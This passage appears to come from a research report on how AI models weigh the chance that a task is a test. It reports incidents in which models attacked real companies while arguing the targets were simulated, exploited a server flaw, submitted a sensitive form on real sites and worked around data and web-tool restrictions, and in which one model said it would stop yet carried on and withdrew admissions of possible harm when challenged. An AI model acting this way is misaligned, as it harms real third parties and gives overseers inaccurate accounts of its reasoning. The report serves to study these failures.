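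The figure fell when the model was challenged to justify what it was doing, although it had learned nothing new about the target. A credence should not respond to such a challenge. This counts against a simpler reading, in which the model may look confident that it was in a test and careless about the remaining risk, since with the payoffs in the records example even a 2% chance that the target was real would have been enough reason to stop. Across the replays in which the model admitted some chance of real harm, the same challenge led it to withdraw the admission 56% of the time and to stop or scale back only 7% of the time. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when the investigators described its answer as a private note.

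Another experiment makes it harder to attribute the model's behaviour to a sincere belief that the system was simulated. Shortly before the model committed to its plan, investigators added evidence that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the system was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time. If its behaviour had depended on that belief, the new evidence should have made a large difference. The model abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated route instead.

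Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, about 1% of the model's actions included a clear statement that the evidence came from real systems. The model seems to have fitted its forecast to what it was already doing. The cautious model that reports an 8% chance of a test makes the same mistake, although its actions are much safer.

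Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, and tools for reading the model's internal activity showed only weak signs of unspoken doubt. In July, Anthropic had said that Claude attacked the targets because it believed they were simulated. The company now thinks that claim was too strong to base only on what the model said.

An unreleased research model came closer to simple carelessness. Investigators returned to the point where it had recognised a real company and wrote the start of its next piece of reasoning. It backed off in every run when they wrote that the environment was real, and in none when they wrote that it was simulated. In other replays, they asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that the target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 cases but carried on in 210 of those, usually arguing that the target was simulated. One interpretation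 is that it based its decision on which story was more likely, when it should have considered whether the chance of doing real harm was small enough to ignore.

Giving this model a safer option changed its behavior greatly. When investigators told it that it could abandon a broken exercise without penalty, it did so in every run within four turns of losing contact with its original target.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the security exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had said the environment was fake. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one. Anthropic suggests that training models in simulations may make them more likely to assume they are in one. A model that always assumes this could be right 99 times out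 of 100, with all the real damage it does occurring in the remaining case.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less severe behaviour. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The known cases had minimal real-world impact.

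These actions alone do not show whether Claude confused a credence with a decision weight. A model that submits a real form might think the site is a mock-up, think it has permission, or not consider the question. In one of the September incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but a notice forbidding access stopped most of the attacks.

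### One policy in many conversations

A developer can run the same model in many conversations at once. Copies that receive similar inputs tend to make similar choices, so each copy's decision is partly a decision about what all of them will do, like Beauty's decision to buy a coupon. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four separate runs mistook the same real company for their fictional target. But copies do not always agree. When Anthropic replayed the research model's attempt to work out whether the internet was real, the model decided in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation.

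Suppose a developer runs 900 copies of a model in tests and 100 on real tasks, and no copy can tell whether it is being tested. Each copy should report a 90% chance that it is in a test. With the payoffs above, if every copy deletes records, they gain 900 units in the tests and do 10,000 units of harm in the real tasks. Deleting is a bad policy for the same reason it was a bad choice for a single copy, even though 90% is still the right forecast.

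The number of copies can also change which action is best. Suppose 1,000 copies are each deciding whether to send a payment through the same backup server, which has a 1% chance of being faulty. A successful payment gains 1 unit and a single failure loses 50. A copy that considers only its own payment expects to gain 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49, so it sends the payment. But if 1,000 simultaneous failures would bring down the payment system and lose 500,000 units, the policy of sending has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 500,000 = −4,010.

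The copies should therefore refuse, although each still thinks the server has only a 1% chance of being faulty. An observer who looked at one conversation would infer a credence of at least 2%, since a single payment stops being worthwhile at that probability. If a copy reported a higher probability to explain its caution, an engineer might replace a server that was probably fine.

Matolcsi's general rule, given in his discussion of the oracle, is to work out whose decisions are correlated with yours, estimate the effect of each, and add up the effects. Armstrong's derivation of Beauty's price follows the same pattern. This report offers only an argument for applying the rule to language models. The four runs of Opus 4.7 show that copies can make the same mistake, but they don't show whether a model takes its copies into account when it chooses or states a probability.

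Sometimes the number of copies is evidence. Suppose a fault has two equally likely causes. One would produce an error message in 1 of a million conversations, and the other in 99 of them. A copy that sees the message should be 99% confident in the second cause, because Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by 99.

If the developer instead tosses a coin and starts one copy of the model if it lands heads and 99 if it lands tails, each copy is in Beauty's position. A model that reported its betting odds as its credence would change its forecast of the coin whenever the developer switched between caring about the copies' total winnings and caring about their average.
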